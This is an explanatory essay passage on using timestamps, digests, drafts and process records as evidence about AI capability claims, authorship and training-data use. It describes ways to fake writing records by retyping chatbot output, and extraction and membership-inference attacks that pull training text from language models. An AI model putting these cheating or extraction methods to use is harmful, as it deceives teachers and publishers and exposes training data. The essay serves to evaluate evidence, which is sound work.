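Revealing only the successes matters less for a proof than for a forecast. A mathematician who timestamps 1,024 attempts and reveals the only correct one still has a correct proof. The number of attempts matters when someone uses the proof to show how capable an AI system is. For example, OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that an unreleased model had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A model that solved ten problems out of twelve would be far more reliable than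 one that solved ten out of a thousand.

### Why short texts need a salt

A digest hides a text only if nobody can guess the text. Suppose the forecaster is honest and publishes one digest of her ten answers, written as a string such as YNNYYNYNNY. Anyone can compute the digests of all 1,024 possible strings in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. A digest of a name, a date or a phone number can be guessed the same way.

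To prevent this, she adds a *salt*, a long random string, to her answers before computing the digest. When she reveals her answers, she reveals the salt too. With a 128-bit salt, a guesser would have to try up to 2<sup>128</sup> salts for each possible set of answers. She must keep the salt safe, because without it she can't show that her answers match the digest.

She should also fix the salt's length in advance. If she commits to the string "481712 deaths", she could later say either that the salt was 4817 and her forecast was 12 deaths, or that the salt was 48171 and her forecast was 2 deaths. Both versions give the same digest because the string is the same.

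OpenTimestamps adds a random salt automatically, but software that requests an RFC 3161 token normally sends the plain digest, so a TSA could recover a short text by guessing. A 2,000-word essay doesn't need a salt unless someone already has a copy or a close draft and wants to confirm that it is the one she timestamped.

### The First Proof exercise

In February 2026, commitments helped settle whether AI systems had solved research problems themselves or found the answers somewhere. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. They had proved an answer to each but had never put the proofs online or mentioned them in a talk. They posted the encrypted answers on the project's website and released them about a week later, on 13 February.

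Encryption can do much the same job as a digest. The encrypted file is public, so its owner can't replace it unnoticed, and anyone who later gets the key can check what it contains. Unlike a digest, the public file also protects the text from being lost, but a thief who got the key could read everything. Some common encryption methods also allow a careful cheat to prepare one file that opens to two different texts with two different keys. Publishing a digest of the answers as well would prevent that. Nobody has suggested that the First Proof mathematicians cheated.

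The exercise came close to ruling out copying in both directions. The mathematicians had committed to their proofs before any company sent in an answer, so they couldn't have taken them from the AI systems. A system that finished before the proofs were released couldn't have found them on the internet. The remaining risk came from testing, because Abouzaid and colleagues had earlier tried about 20 questions on Google's and OpenAI's models. They turned off the setting that shares conversations for training, but knew that Google would keep the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. They say they tried to keep the answers private throughout.

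Google DeepMind had to show that its answers predated the release. Its researchers couldn't get internal permission to publish in time, so they e-mailed their solutions to the organisers at 11:07 p.m. Pacific time on 13 February, 52 minutes before the deadline. They published them five days later, and Mohammed Abouzaid, who led the exercise, confirmed that the solutions existed before the deadline. This is good evidence, but the public has to trust his word. A digest posted at 11:07 would have let anyone check the date without revealing the proofs.

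The e-mail also contained a mistake. DeepMind had run two versions of its system, Aletheia A and Aletheia B. According to *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026), the file labelled as version A's solution to problem 10 was really version B's, and version A's was missing. The team added it later, so the early date doesn't cover it. The mistake did little harm in this case because experts judged both solutions correct.

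OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) puts the release of its attempts at midnight, one minute after the official answers were due out. Unlike DeepMind's e-mail, that release time doesn't by itself rule out copying, although nobody could have copied and rewritten ten research proofs in a minute. A digest published an hour earlier would have ruled it out, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention one.

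The two companies' results also show how much it matters to choose among several attempts. By the majority view of the experts DeepMind consulted, version A solved four problems and version B solved five. Taking the better answer to each problem gave DeepMind six out of ten. DeepMind published the results of both versions, so readers can see the effect of choosing. OpenAI said that for some problems it had presented the best of "a few attempts", but did not say how many. It thought five of its attempts were probably correct, and it withdrew an earlier claim to have solved problem 2.

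None of these dates could show how much humans had helped. Lauren Williams, one of the First Proof mathematicians, asked in Scientific American, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" OpenAI's staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and had asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts commented on them. DeepMind said no human had intervened in generating its solutions, and published the prompts and outputs.

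The organisers dealt with these problems in the next round by running the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes how they tested and graded OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that university teams had built on public models. When the examiner runs the test, nobody has to prove when an answer arrived, and the examiner knows how many attempts there were.

### Anthropic's digests of undisclosed software flaws

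On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company couldn't describe most of them, because criminals could have used them before anyone fixed the software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists 15 digests of reports and attack programs. Each has a short label naming its subject, such as a way past a phone's lock screen or a flaw in a cryptography library. Anthropic promised to replace each digest with the file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline would be 20 August.

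Once Anthropic publishes a file, anyone can compute its digest and confirm that the company had that exact file when the digest appeared. Until then, the digests establish very little, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files "could be empty".

The date also depends on other people's records, because the digests are on Anthropic's website and the company can edit the page, as it did two days later to update the list of authors. A sceptic should look for a copy that a web archive or a reader saved in April.

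Carlini and colleagues say that the flaws stay secret because nobody can work out a file from its digest, and that for similar reasons Anthropic can't later reveal a different file with the same digest. Because Anthropic chose the files itself, the second guarantee depends on how hard it is to find a collision, meaning two files with the same digest. This makes no difference in practice, because the digests come from the 224-bit version of the SHA-3 digest function, and a brute-force search for a collision would take about 2<sup>112</sup> attempts.

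Suppose an independent researcher reports one of these flaws in June, and Anthropic then reveals a matching file from April. The earlier date would show that Anthropic hadn't learned of the flaw from the researcher's report. It wouldn't show that the researcher had learned of it from Anthropic, since two people can find the same bug independently. It also wouldn't show that the model found the flaw, because an employee could have written the file.

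The list limits how selectively Anthropic can reveal its files, because the company promised to publish at least these 15 and readers would notice if one never appeared. But Anthropic chose which flaws to list, so 15 excellent reports wouldn't confirm that there were thousands more.

### Why no date can establish originality

Suppose two students timestamp essays on the same afternoon. One has copied a 1998 magazine article, replacing words with synonyms. The other has written an original reply to the same article. A TSA would give them equally valid tokens. Somebody has to read both essays and the article to find out which essay is original.

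A date can rule out some possible sources. If the essays date from March 2025, neither student copied from a book written that May. But every earlier work remains a possible source. An earlier timestamp on an essay would leave fewer of them, but it wouldn't show whether the student copied from one.

Under copyright law, a later text that matches an earlier one can also be original if it was written independently. For an idea or a proof, people usually want to know what it added to earlier work, which also requires a comparison. In First Proof, for instance, problem 7 had appeared as an open question in a book by Shmuel Weinberger, one of the organisers. He and two colleagues later solved it but kept the proof private, and Aletheia then produced its own. The human proof is certainly older, but Abouzaid and colleagues note that a question can have several correct proofs. A mathematician would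 therefore have to read both, along with the papers they build on, to decide whether Aletheia's contained a new idea.

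## Records of the writing process as evidence of who or what wrote a text

A single date can't show who wrote a text, so people accused of using AI usually offer records of how they made the work, such as drafts, edit logs, prompts or recordings. These records can support a claim of authorship, but most come from the person under suspicion.

### A chain of dated drafts

Suppose the writer of the essay had also timestamped her file on four evenings in February 2025.

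| Timestamp | Words | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | 310 | Notes and an opening paragraph |
| 17 February | 1,150 | An argument in three parts |
| 21 February | 1,420 | No second part, and a new example |
| 27 February | 2,160 | A new ending |
| 3 March | 2,000 | Cuts throughout |

Someone who stole the finished essay on 4 March could invent plausible drafts, but he couldn't get February timestamps for them. A writer who thought of lying only after somebody accused her couldn't get earlier timestamps for invented drafts either. The drafts also contain material that the final text lacks, so an editor could ask the writer why she dropped the second part, and a thief would have to make up an answer.

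Other people's records can strengthen the chain. If a friend suggested the new example in an e-mail on 20 February, its appearance in the next day's draft is evidence that the essay was still being written that week.

But faking a series of drafts takes some planning but very little work. A cheat who got the full 2,000 words from a chatbot on 11 February could delete sections and roughen sentences to produce "earlier" drafts, then timestamp them in order over three weeks. She could also ask the chatbot for notes on the first evening and a better version every few days.

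### Version histories, keystroke logs, recordings and prompts

More detailed records make faking harder, though how much harder depends largely on who controls them.

| Record | Who controls it | How somebody could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Version history in an online editor | The company dates the changes, but the writer decides what to type | Retype a chatbot's answer, or have software type it with pauses and mistakes |
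| Versions saved on the writer's own computer | The writer | Reset the clock and save a series of files in one afternoon |
| Keystroke log | Whoever runs the logging software | Retype the answer, or invent the timings if she controls the software |
| Screen recording | The writer, unless an examiner makes it | Read the answer from a phone beside the computer |
| Saved prompts | The writer has a copy, and the AI company may have another | Edit her copy, or leave out conversations with a different chatbot |

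An online editor's history is often the best evidence an ordinary writer has. The company that runs the editor usually has no interest in the dispute, and the writer can't back-date a change on its servers. The history would show if someone pasted in 1,500 words at once, but a paste can be innocent, for example if the writer drafted the passage in another program. Retyping leaves no such trace. At 40 words a minute, a cheat could retype a 2,000-word essay in 50 minutes, and software could do it unattended.

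Saved prompts help a writer who admits using AI and wants credit for what she contributed. For that purpose, the AI company's copy is much better evidence than a text file on her computer. Saved prompts can't show that a writer never used AI, because she may have used another chatbot as well.

In *Cryptographic Proof of Process (CPoP)*, Condrey (2026) objects that screen recordings and keystroke logs invade the writer's privacy and that nobody can check them without trusting whoever stores them. He also criticises a browser extension by GPTZero, a maker of AI detectors, which replays the writing of a Google document and evaluates the typing with a secret method. The Authors Guild's "Human Authored" label for books relies on the author's word.

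### Proof of Process

Condrey, of the company WritersLogic, wants to replace these with an open format that anyone can check. He has described it in a series of *Internet-Drafts*, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF, which publishes internet standards such as RFC 3161. *Proof of Process* (Condrey, 2026) presented the first version in February 2026.

In his scheme, software on the writer's computer takes a *checkpoint* at regular intervals, by default every 30 seconds in the latest version. A checkpoint contains a digest of the text so far, its length, the number of characters the writer has added and deleted, and the digest of the previous checkpoint. It can also contain the gaps between keystrokes, in milliseconds, and readings of the computer's temperature. It doesn't contain the text or record which keys the writer pressed.

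At the end, the software bundles the checkpoints into an *evidence packet*. A publisher or an independent firm checks the packet and issues a signed report.

A paste counts as one editing operation, whatever its length. If checkpoint 41 lists 3,000 new characters and a single operation, the verifier knows that the writer pasted them in. Each checkpoint includes the digest of the one before, so the writer can't later make the paste look like typing without recomputing every checkpoint that follows. But she could do that on her own computer, so the chain also needs an outside timestamp or a signature with a key she can't misuse.

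#### Showing that time has passed

The first versions used *verifiable delay functions*, which were meant to make recomputing slow. A verifiable delay function is a calculation whose steps must be done in order, so extra computers don't speed it up, but whose result is quick to check. One kind squares a number repeatedly. In a toy version, the program starts with 5, squares it, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which gives 25. Repeating this gives 31, then 4. A second computer can't help by starting from 31, because nobody knows that number until the first computer finds it. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can take a shortcut, so a real function uses a number that nobody can factor.

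If each checkpoint requires a calculation that takes at least 30 seconds, 120 checkpoints show that at least an hour passed, but not when it passed or what the writer did during that time.

The latest version of the protocol submitted to the IETF, dated 18 February, is *Proof of Process (PoP)* (Condrey, 2026). It replaces verifiable delay functions with a simpler method, which Condrey says does not formally qualify as one. The software first runs a function that needs 64 megabytes of memory, which limits the advantage of specialised chips. It then hashes the result 10,000 times in a row and puts all the intermediate values in a Merkle tree. The root of the tree determines 20 random positions, and the verifier checks only the steps at those positions. A cheat who skips a tenth of the steps has a 0.9<sup>20</sup> chance of escaping notice, or about 12%.

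The required calculation is far too short to show that somebody spent an hour writing. By Condrey's figures, the memory-intensive part takes 50 to 100 milliseconds and the 10,000 hashes add about one more. A forger could therefore produce valid calculations for an hour of checkpoints in 6 to 12 seconds. At the strictest of the three levels, the same hour would take about 13 to 25 seconds. The draft says that the calculation runs throughout each interval, but verifiers only have to reject packets that fall below the minimum. The packet's claimed duration is only a number that the software writes down.

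Timestamps would solve much of this problem. If the writer got a TSA to stamp the first checkpoint at 14:00 and another at 15:00, and each later checkpoint depended on the latest timestamp token, a forger couldn't compute the whole chain in advance. The second version of the draft makes such timestamps optional.

#### The threats that the drafts admit

Programs that check a computer's state normally protect its owner from intruders, but here, as Condrey acknowledges, the owner is the suspect. An author can modify the software, change the clock and feed in invented keystrokes. If the signing key is also in ordinary software, he writes, the author "can forge all behavioral claims", so a record signed this way suits only low-stakes uses.

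Stricter levels keep the key in a security chip. The chip makes it harder to forge a packet without the right device, but it doesn't stop the owner of that device from typing out a chatbot's essay. Condrey calls retyping the "canonical" attack. His verifier would look for several signs of it:

- People composing a text tend to pause before difficult passages, while people copying one type more evenly. The verifier flags a packet if the correlation between difficulty and pauses is below 0.2.
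- Composing involves going back to delete, rephrase and move text. Copying produces a steady stream of new characters with small corrections.
- Retyping takes real time, which makes it expensive to fake documents in bulk.

None of these is conclusive. A careful writer may compose a paragraph in her head and type it without stopping, and a cheat can pause and rephrase as she copies. Condrey concedes that retyping remains practical for short documents and for anyone with enough at stake. He estimates that faking 5,000 words would take more than eight hours of continuous typing, but that is only about ten words a minute. An ordinary typist could copy them in about two hours, plus some time for faked pauses and revisions.

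The second version of the draft *Proof of Process* (Condrey, 2026) contradicts itself about what a record of the writing process proves. Its summary says a verifier can "cryptographically distinguish" human keystrokes from machine output. A few pages later, it disclaims any ability to tell human writing from AI writing, and says that irregular typing is consistent with human input but doesn't prove human thought. The more cautious statement is right, because cryptography can protect the recorded timings from later changes, but whether they came from someone composing a text is a statistical guess.

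The guess can still be useful. For instance, the draft describes a "bookend" pattern, in which the opening and closing of a document look different from the middle. A teacher who saw this pattern might ask a student how she wrote her introduction and conclusion. The format leaves the teacher to decide whether the way she wrote them broke any rule.

Keystroke timings can also identify a person. The February protocol recommends rounding them to at least five milliseconds, and verifiers are expected to delete them after use. An anonymous author who hands them over still risks being identified.

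#### The standing of the drafts

Proof of Process is one man's proposal, and the IETF has not endorsed it. In slides for the IETF's March 2026 meeting, Condrey asked its working group on remote attestation to take it up, and the group gave him 15 minutes on its agenda. The IETF lists the February protocol as an individual draft that expired on 22 August 2026. Condrey's working copy from March renames the scheme and adds *tool receipts*, in which an AI program signs a statement of what it contributed to the text. Like the edit history in a content credential, these receipts would record only the tools that take part, so a writer who secretly used a chatbot on her phone would leave no receipt.

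### Two accusations of using AI

In August 2026 Thelyson Orelien was the success of the French literary season. *Rentrée littéraire 2026* (Chauvin, 2026) reports that his novel *C'était ça ou mourir* won the Fnac prize and a place on the Goncourt selection. An anonymous account on X then accused him of writing it almost entirely with AI. According to *Thélyson Orélien, de "phénomène littéraire" à polémique sur l'IA* (Bock, 2026), journalists retested his prose and found old plagiarism. On 24 September, RTL's *Je préfère prendre un peu de recul* (2026) reported that Orelien described the affair as an attempt to silence him.

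Orélien gave his first detailed answer on 13 October. 24matins' *Thélyson Orélien nie l'IA dans son roman, mais admet des plagiats* (2026) reports that he denied that AI had written the novel, but admitted to plagiarism earlier in his career and apologised. The admission made him a less credible witness, but that plagiarism is not evidence that he used a chatbot for this book.

Traces of AI tags in Thélyson Orélien's working files gave Boreal, his Canadian publisher, better evidence than detector scores. Such a trace suggests that an AI tool handled the file or some of its text, but it doesn't show whether the tool wrote a chapter, translated a paragraph or corrected the spelling. Jonniaux (2026) reported in *Scandale Thélyson Orélien* on 22 October that Boreal had dropped Orélien, and the headline said he had used AI after all.

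Readers seem to have minded less than Boreal did. RTL's *Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout* (2026) reported sales of nearly 65,000 copies in six weeks, peaking after the accusations.

Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York, had a better outcome with less evidence. Turnitin's AI detector classified his history essay as machine-written, and the university found that he had broken its rules. Newby denied it and pointed to other detectors that classified the essay as human. He sued, and in early 2026 a New York judge held that the finding had no valid basis and ordered the university to clear his record.

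The judge didn't have to decide who wrote the essay, because a court reviewing a university's decision asks whether the decision was reasonable. Newby could therefore win without a keystroke log. A publisher that has lost confidence in a novelist may be free to drop him without proving anything in court, so he needs evidence that will persuade the publisher.

Detector scores were a poor basis for punishing anyone. Condrey cites a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which detectors misclassified over 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. Newer detectors may do better, but if students at a large university submit 50,000 honest essays, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them will still produce 500 false accusations. An edit history is a much better starting point for questioning a student, but she may not have one if her writing program didn't keep it.

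### *A Single Piece of American Cheese*

A process record is more useful when the author admits using AI and claims credit for the rest. In 2024 Kent Keirsey, chief executive of the image-software company Invoke, applied to register a copyright in *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture made entirely of AI-generated parts. The US Copyright Office refused the application.

Keirsey then submitted a time-lapse video and an explanation of how he had worked. He had started from a generated image and gone through about 35 rounds of *inpainting*, in which the user marks an area, describes what should replace it, and has the model redraw only that area. The Office registered the picture in January 2025. The copyright covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material, but not the material itself.

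The Office needed to know whether a person had made enough creative choices. The video showed which areas he had marked, in what order, and which results he had kept or replaced. The finished picture alone might not have shown this, because someone could have got a similar one from a single prompt. A timestamp on the picture couldn't have helped, because nobody had asked when he made it.

Registration is an administrative step, and no opponent challenged the video. In a lawsuit, a defendant could ask for the original project files and question Keirsey about them. The copyright is also narrow. Copying the whole composition would probably infringe it, but copying one generated fragment, such as the slice of cheese, might not.

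#### Prompts and effort

The Copyright Office published its report on AI and copyrightability the same week. It concluded that prompts alone don't currently give a user enough control over the output to make her its author. In one example, the user had asked for a picture of a cat in glasses, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe, but the system determined the cat's breed, colouring and pose. The Office also said that a person can own what she contributes herself, such as a drawing that remains visible in the output or a creative arrangement of generated parts.

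A long record doesn't necessarily support a claim to copyright. The US Copyright Office compared repeated prompting to rolling the dice again, because the user gets more results to choose from but no more control over each. Hours of work don't count either, since US copyright protects creative choices, not labour. Condrey says Proof of Process documents the "provenance of effort", but a packet could show ten hours of effort without showing whether any of it was creative.

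Jason Allen has tested this position in court. He says he entered at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture in 2023 because he wouldn't give up his claim to the parts Midjourney generated. Allen sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024 (*Allen v. Perlmutter*), and in August 2025 he asked the judge to rule in his favour without a trial.

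The two sides disagree mostly about the law rather than about what Allen did. If prompting can be authorship, as he argues, a saved list of 624 prompts is direct evidence of it. In the Office's view, even a perfect list with a timestamp on every prompt would only record instructions he gave to a machine.

### Chinese courts and the original record

Chinese courts have been more willing to accept prompting as creative work, which makes records of the process more important. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a man's copyright in a picture of a young woman that he had made with Stable Diffusion. He had chosen the prompts and settings and adjusted them until he liked the result, and he could show the court how he had made the picture.

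Later claimants lost because they couldn't show enough creative input. In a case from Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, a designer surnamed Feng sued over pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs that she had made with Midjourney. She hadn't kept the original record of her process, and when she entered her prompts again, the program produced different pictures. The court found that she hadn't shown enough creative input and rejected her claim.

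The Beijing Internet Court reached a similar result in a case it publicised in September 2025. The plaintiff claimed copyright in an AI-generated picture of a cat pendant. He couldn't produce records from the time he made it and offered a simulation he had carried out afterwards. The court did not accept the simulation as a substitute. It held that somebody who claims copyright in AI output must explain and prove his creative contribution, for example with the prompts and evidence of how he selected and changed the results.

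If the plaintiff had timestamped his prompts and intermediate pictures as he worked, he could have shown that he didn't invent them later for the lawsuit. (Chinese courts have rules for evidence that a party has anchored in a blockchain.) The judge would still have had to decide whether his choices were creative.

### Tying an AI image to the person who made it

Feng's difficulty was partly technical. A *diffusion model* makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step, guided by the prompt. A number called the *seed* determines the starting noise. The program should produce the same picture again, or very nearly, if the model, prompt, settings and seed are all unchanged, but a new seed gives a different picture.

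Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content*, propose using the seed to show who generated a picture. In their scheme, the author doesn't pick the seed directly:

1. She registers a public identifier, such as a name that nobody else uses.
2. Her software hashes the identifier together with the prompt, the settings and some random bits. The result is the seed.
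3. She generates pictures, changing the random bits whenever she wants a new one, and keeps the inputs for each picture she likes.
4. If somebody disputes her authorship, she reveals the inputs. An adjudicator generates the picture again, measures how closely it resembles the disputed one, and estimates how likely a random seed would be to give so close a match.

A thief who wants to claim the picture must find inputs under his own identifier that produce nearly the same image. He can't choose the seed, because the hash determines it. If he adjusts the prompt to steer the model towards the stolen picture, the seed changes too and he has to start again. Under standard assumptions about the hash function, he can do no better than guessing.

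Lee and colleagues tested the scheme on two versions of Stable Diffusion, 2.1 and XL. They altered pictures by adding noise, compressing them, shifting or stretching them, and running them through a model again. They report that the chance of a random guess matching as well as the true author's inputs can still be as low as 2<sup>−50</sup>, or about one in a million billion. In one example, a compressed copy had a similarity score of 8.6 and a copy that only partly overlapped with the original had a score of 7.5. Both met that standard. The figure is for a single guess, so a thief who made 2<sup>30</sup> guesses, about a billion pictures, would have roughly one chance in a million of matching that well.

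Nobody measured a probability as small as 2<sup>−50</sup> directly, since that would take around 2<sup>50</sup> pictures. The adjudicator generates far fewer and extrapolates, assuming that very high scores become rare at a certain rate. Lee and colleagues support this assumption with theory and experiments, but a court should treat 2<sup>−50</sup> as an estimate from a statistical model, not an observed error rate. In practice, the thief's best chance may be a software error or a dispute over who registered the identifier.

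The scheme also uses no secret, so anyone could enter the writer's identifier and generate an offensive picture in her name. A match therefore supports her claim that she made a picture, but is weak evidence against her if she denies making it. She must plan ahead, because the method can't cover pictures she made with an ordinary seed. The adjudicator also needs the same version of the model, which might be hard to find in ten years if a company ran it privately.

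In the US, a successful proof might show only that she entered a prompt, which the Copyright Office considers insufficient for authorship. In China, the same proof could provide the kind of record that Feng lacked.

### Putting the time into AI-generated text

Text from a chatbot has no seed that a user can easily save, and people copy it without any file attached. *TimeMark* (Che, Du and Gao, 2026) proposes hiding the time of generation in the words themselves. The proposal is meant for disputes between two users who publish similar AI-generated texts, where outsiders can see only when each text was published. A timestamp that a user adds afterwards would date the file she saved, not when the model wrote the text.

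Their method is a kind of watermark. Before choosing each word, a model assigns a probability to every candidate. A watermarking program uses a secret key to pick which candidates to favour and makes those slightly more likely. A reader won't notice, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured words. The program can also encode a message by varying which words it favours.

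Che and colleagues give three reasons why encoding the date as a watermark's message makes poor evidence. Existing methods make more mistakes as the message gets longer. A user who collects enough output from the same period may learn which words the program favours and forge the mark. The AI company itself can also generate a text today and mark it with last year's date.

TimeMark puts the time in the key instead. The key changes over time through a one-way function, so the system can compute the next key but not the previous one. A secure device under a regulator's supervision holds the keys, so the company can't use an old one. The message is a fresh string of random bits for each text, so a forger has no fixed pattern to learn. A second layer of encoding lets a verifier check that the recovered bits are right, and an error-correcting code repairs some mistakes. The key that produces a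 valid result shows when the model wrote the text.

Che and colleagues say the design can in theory recover the time with 100% accuracy, and that their experiments support its use as evidence in court. That accuracy can't hold for every text a court might see, because an error-correcting code can repair only a limited number of changes. Paraphrased and very short texts are a problem, as they are for other text watermarks. Realistically, the design would recover the right time from a long, nearly unaltered text.

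The protection against back-dating also depends on the regulator. Someone has to keep the old keys, or a way to recover them, or nobody could check last year's texts. Anyone who misuses that access can forge an old date, as can a thief who steals a TSA's key.

An AI company could get part of the benefit more simply by storing a digest of every answer and anchoring the digests each day. A user could then prove when she received a particular answer, provided she kept the exact text. But the watermark stays in the words when somebody copies them into another file. If a man said he wrote a story himself in 2024 and it contained a TimeMark from May 2026, he would have trouble explaining the mark. If the story had no mark, he might have written it, paraphrased a chatbot's version, or used one of the many models that don't add marks.

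## From an earlier text to influence on a model

The writer of the March essay says the October model learned its passage from her. To show this, she needs to establish four things:

1. Her essay existed before the model's training cut-off in June 2025.
2. The company could obtain the text.
3. The text entered the training data.
4. Training on it changed what the model produced.

Her timestamp settles the first point, but she needs other evidence for the rest. She should also check that the passage came from training. Many chatbots search the web while answering, and one that fetched her essay in October could produce a similar passage even if the company never trained on it. She can avoid this problem by asking the same question with web search turned off.

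### What influence means

A text's *influence* on an output is the probability that a model produces the output after training with the text, minus the probability that it does so after the same training without the text. Suppose the company trained 1,000 copies of its model with the essay and 1,000 without it, then asked each copy the same question. If 80 copies in the first group and 50 in the second produced the passage, the essay's influence would be 8% − 5% = 3 percentage points.

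That is a real effect, but most of the 80 copies would have produced the passage anyway. If the essay never made the passage less likely, it caused the passage in 30 of the 80 copies, or 37.5%. A judge asked whether the essay more likely than not caused the passage in the company's actual model would have to say no.

Nobody outside the company could run this experiment, and the company wouldn't want to pay for it. One essay's influence is also likely to be tiny. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. A 2,000-word essay has about 2,700 tokens, less than one five-billionth of that total. The essay could still matter if it contained a phrase or fact that appeared in no other text, especially if many websites had copied the essay.

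The definition doesn't specify what to remove. If a columnist quoted the essay in April and forty people discussed it on a forum, the model could have learned the argument from them. Removing only the essay might then change nothing, while also removing everything it inspired might make the passage disappear. The broader removal matters to a writer who wants credit for an idea, while a claim that the company trained on her file concerns the essay alone.

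### Why an agreed date favours neither side

Suppose the writer timestamps everything she writes, and a judge is considering three explanations for the likeness. The company then accepts that her timestamp is genuine.

| Explanation | Judge's estimate before | Chance of a genuine March timestamp | Judge's estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| She copied the model's answer in October | 50% | 0 | 0% |
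| The model learned the passage from her essay | 10% | 1 | 20% |
| She wrote it in March, and the model got it some other way | 40% | 1 | 80% |

The timestamp doubles the probability that the model learned from her, because it rules out the theory that she copied the model. But it also doubles the probability of the third explanation, which covers both coincidence and a shared source. That explanation is still four times as likely as the model having learned from her, just as it was before the timestamp. If nobody had accused her of copying the model, the date would not have changed either probability.

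To favour copying over coincidence, she needs evidence that is more likely if the model learned from her essay than if it didn't. Suppose her essay misquotes a speech, giving 43% where the speaker said 34%, and the model's passage has the same mistake. The judge might think this 50% likely if the model learned from her essay and 1% likely otherwise. The odds of copying would then rise from 1:4 to 50:4, a probability of about 93%. The company could answer by finding an older article with the same mistake.

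### How the text could have reached the company

From 3 to 10 March, only the essay's digest had left the writer's computer. A model could learn nothing from the digest except its 64 characters, so keeping a text secret weakens a claim that it influenced a model. If she had kept the essay private until July, her timestamp would still prove that she wrote it by March, but she would find it much harder to explain how the essay got into a model with a June cut-off.

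Cut-off dates are not always exact. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) note in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that OpenAI and others acknowledge using some data from after the official date. A model may also lack some data from before the cut-off, because its developer may have last visited a particular website a year earlier.

Once the essay was online, the writer could look for outside records of who collected it. Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the public web, publishes an index of the addresses it has visited and the date of each visit. Many developers train on its collection. An entry for her page from April 2025 would show that a copy was available to them, though a developer may filter out a site before training.

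Her own server's log might also record a visit from the company's crawler. She could have edited the log, but if she had been timestamping her logs every month, the company couldn't accuse her of inventing the April visit after she saw the model's answer in October.

### Getting the model to repeat the text

In an *extraction* test, someone tries to make the model reproduce a text from its training data. If the writer enters her opening sentence and the model continues with her next 50 words exactly, chance is a very poor explanation. Zhang and colleagues estimate the risk of a false accusation as roughly the number of prompts she tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If each of the 50 words had two plausible options, there would be 2<sup>50</sup> continuations, about a million billion, and the risk after 1,000 prompts would be about one in a trillion.

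The estimate assumes that the continuations are about equally plausible, so it doesn't work for a proverb or a standard legal clause. It also fails if her prompt contains the words. An exact match shows only that the model was trained on her wording, possibly from a copy on another site.

Extraction works best for famous books, which appear on the web many times. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes reconstructing a heavily memorised book from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered most of the first Harry Potter book from three of four commercial models, but in most of their experiments they recovered less than a tenth of the text. An essay from a personal website can rarely be extracted, and failing to extract it is not evidence that the developer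 left it out of the training data.

### Testing for membership

Membership inference needs a weaker signal. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it usually predicts a text it was trained on better than it otherwise would. *Perplexity* measures how well the model predicts a text, and lower values mean better predictions. If the model gave three tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of the inverse, 64, which is 4.

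The simplest test flags any text with a low perplexity. This produces many false alarms because every model predicts clichés well. Better tests account for how hard the text is to predict. One called Zlib compares the model's predictions with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. The strongest tests train many *reference models*, some with the text and some without it, and check which group the suspect model resembles.

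Researchers usually rate these tests by their *AUC*, the chance that a test gives a higher score to a text from the training data than to one from outside it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect test gets 1.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested the reference-model method on an unusually large scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained more than 4,000 models, each with up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the ordinary way, with one pass through the data. It rose to almost 0.8 for a model that went through the same data ten times.

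They also examined the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be in one model's training data. Picking 1,000 texts at random would have produced about 500 mistakes, since about half of all the candidate texts had been in the training data. The test clearly did better than that, but 287 of its 1,000 texts had not been in the training data.

Identifying a text as training data also turned out to be quite separate from extracting it. Hayes and colleagues couldn't extract any of the 713 correctly identified texts with a realistic number of attempts. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

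More recent tests haven't done better. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models whose makers publish all the training data. The best methods, which included the simple Zlib test, averaged an AUC of 0.68. Scores improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off. Collections of maths problems were much easier to detect than other text.

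An average score is also little help in judging how far to trust one accusation. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how many training texts a test catches when it wrongly flags very few others, such as 1 in 1,000. Suppose 10,000 writers each test one essay, and the company trained on 1,000 of those essays. A test that catches 10% of training texts correctly flags 100 essays. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,000, it also produces 90 false accusations, compared with 9 if it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000.

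### Why membership inference is seldom sound proof

Even if a membership test performs well on a research model, a court may learn little about how it performs on a commercial one. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can determine how often a test would wrongly indicate that a commercial model was trained on a particular text. To find out, the writer would need to run the test on versions of the company's model trained without her essay, and none exist. Researchers have proposed several substitutes, each with a flaw.

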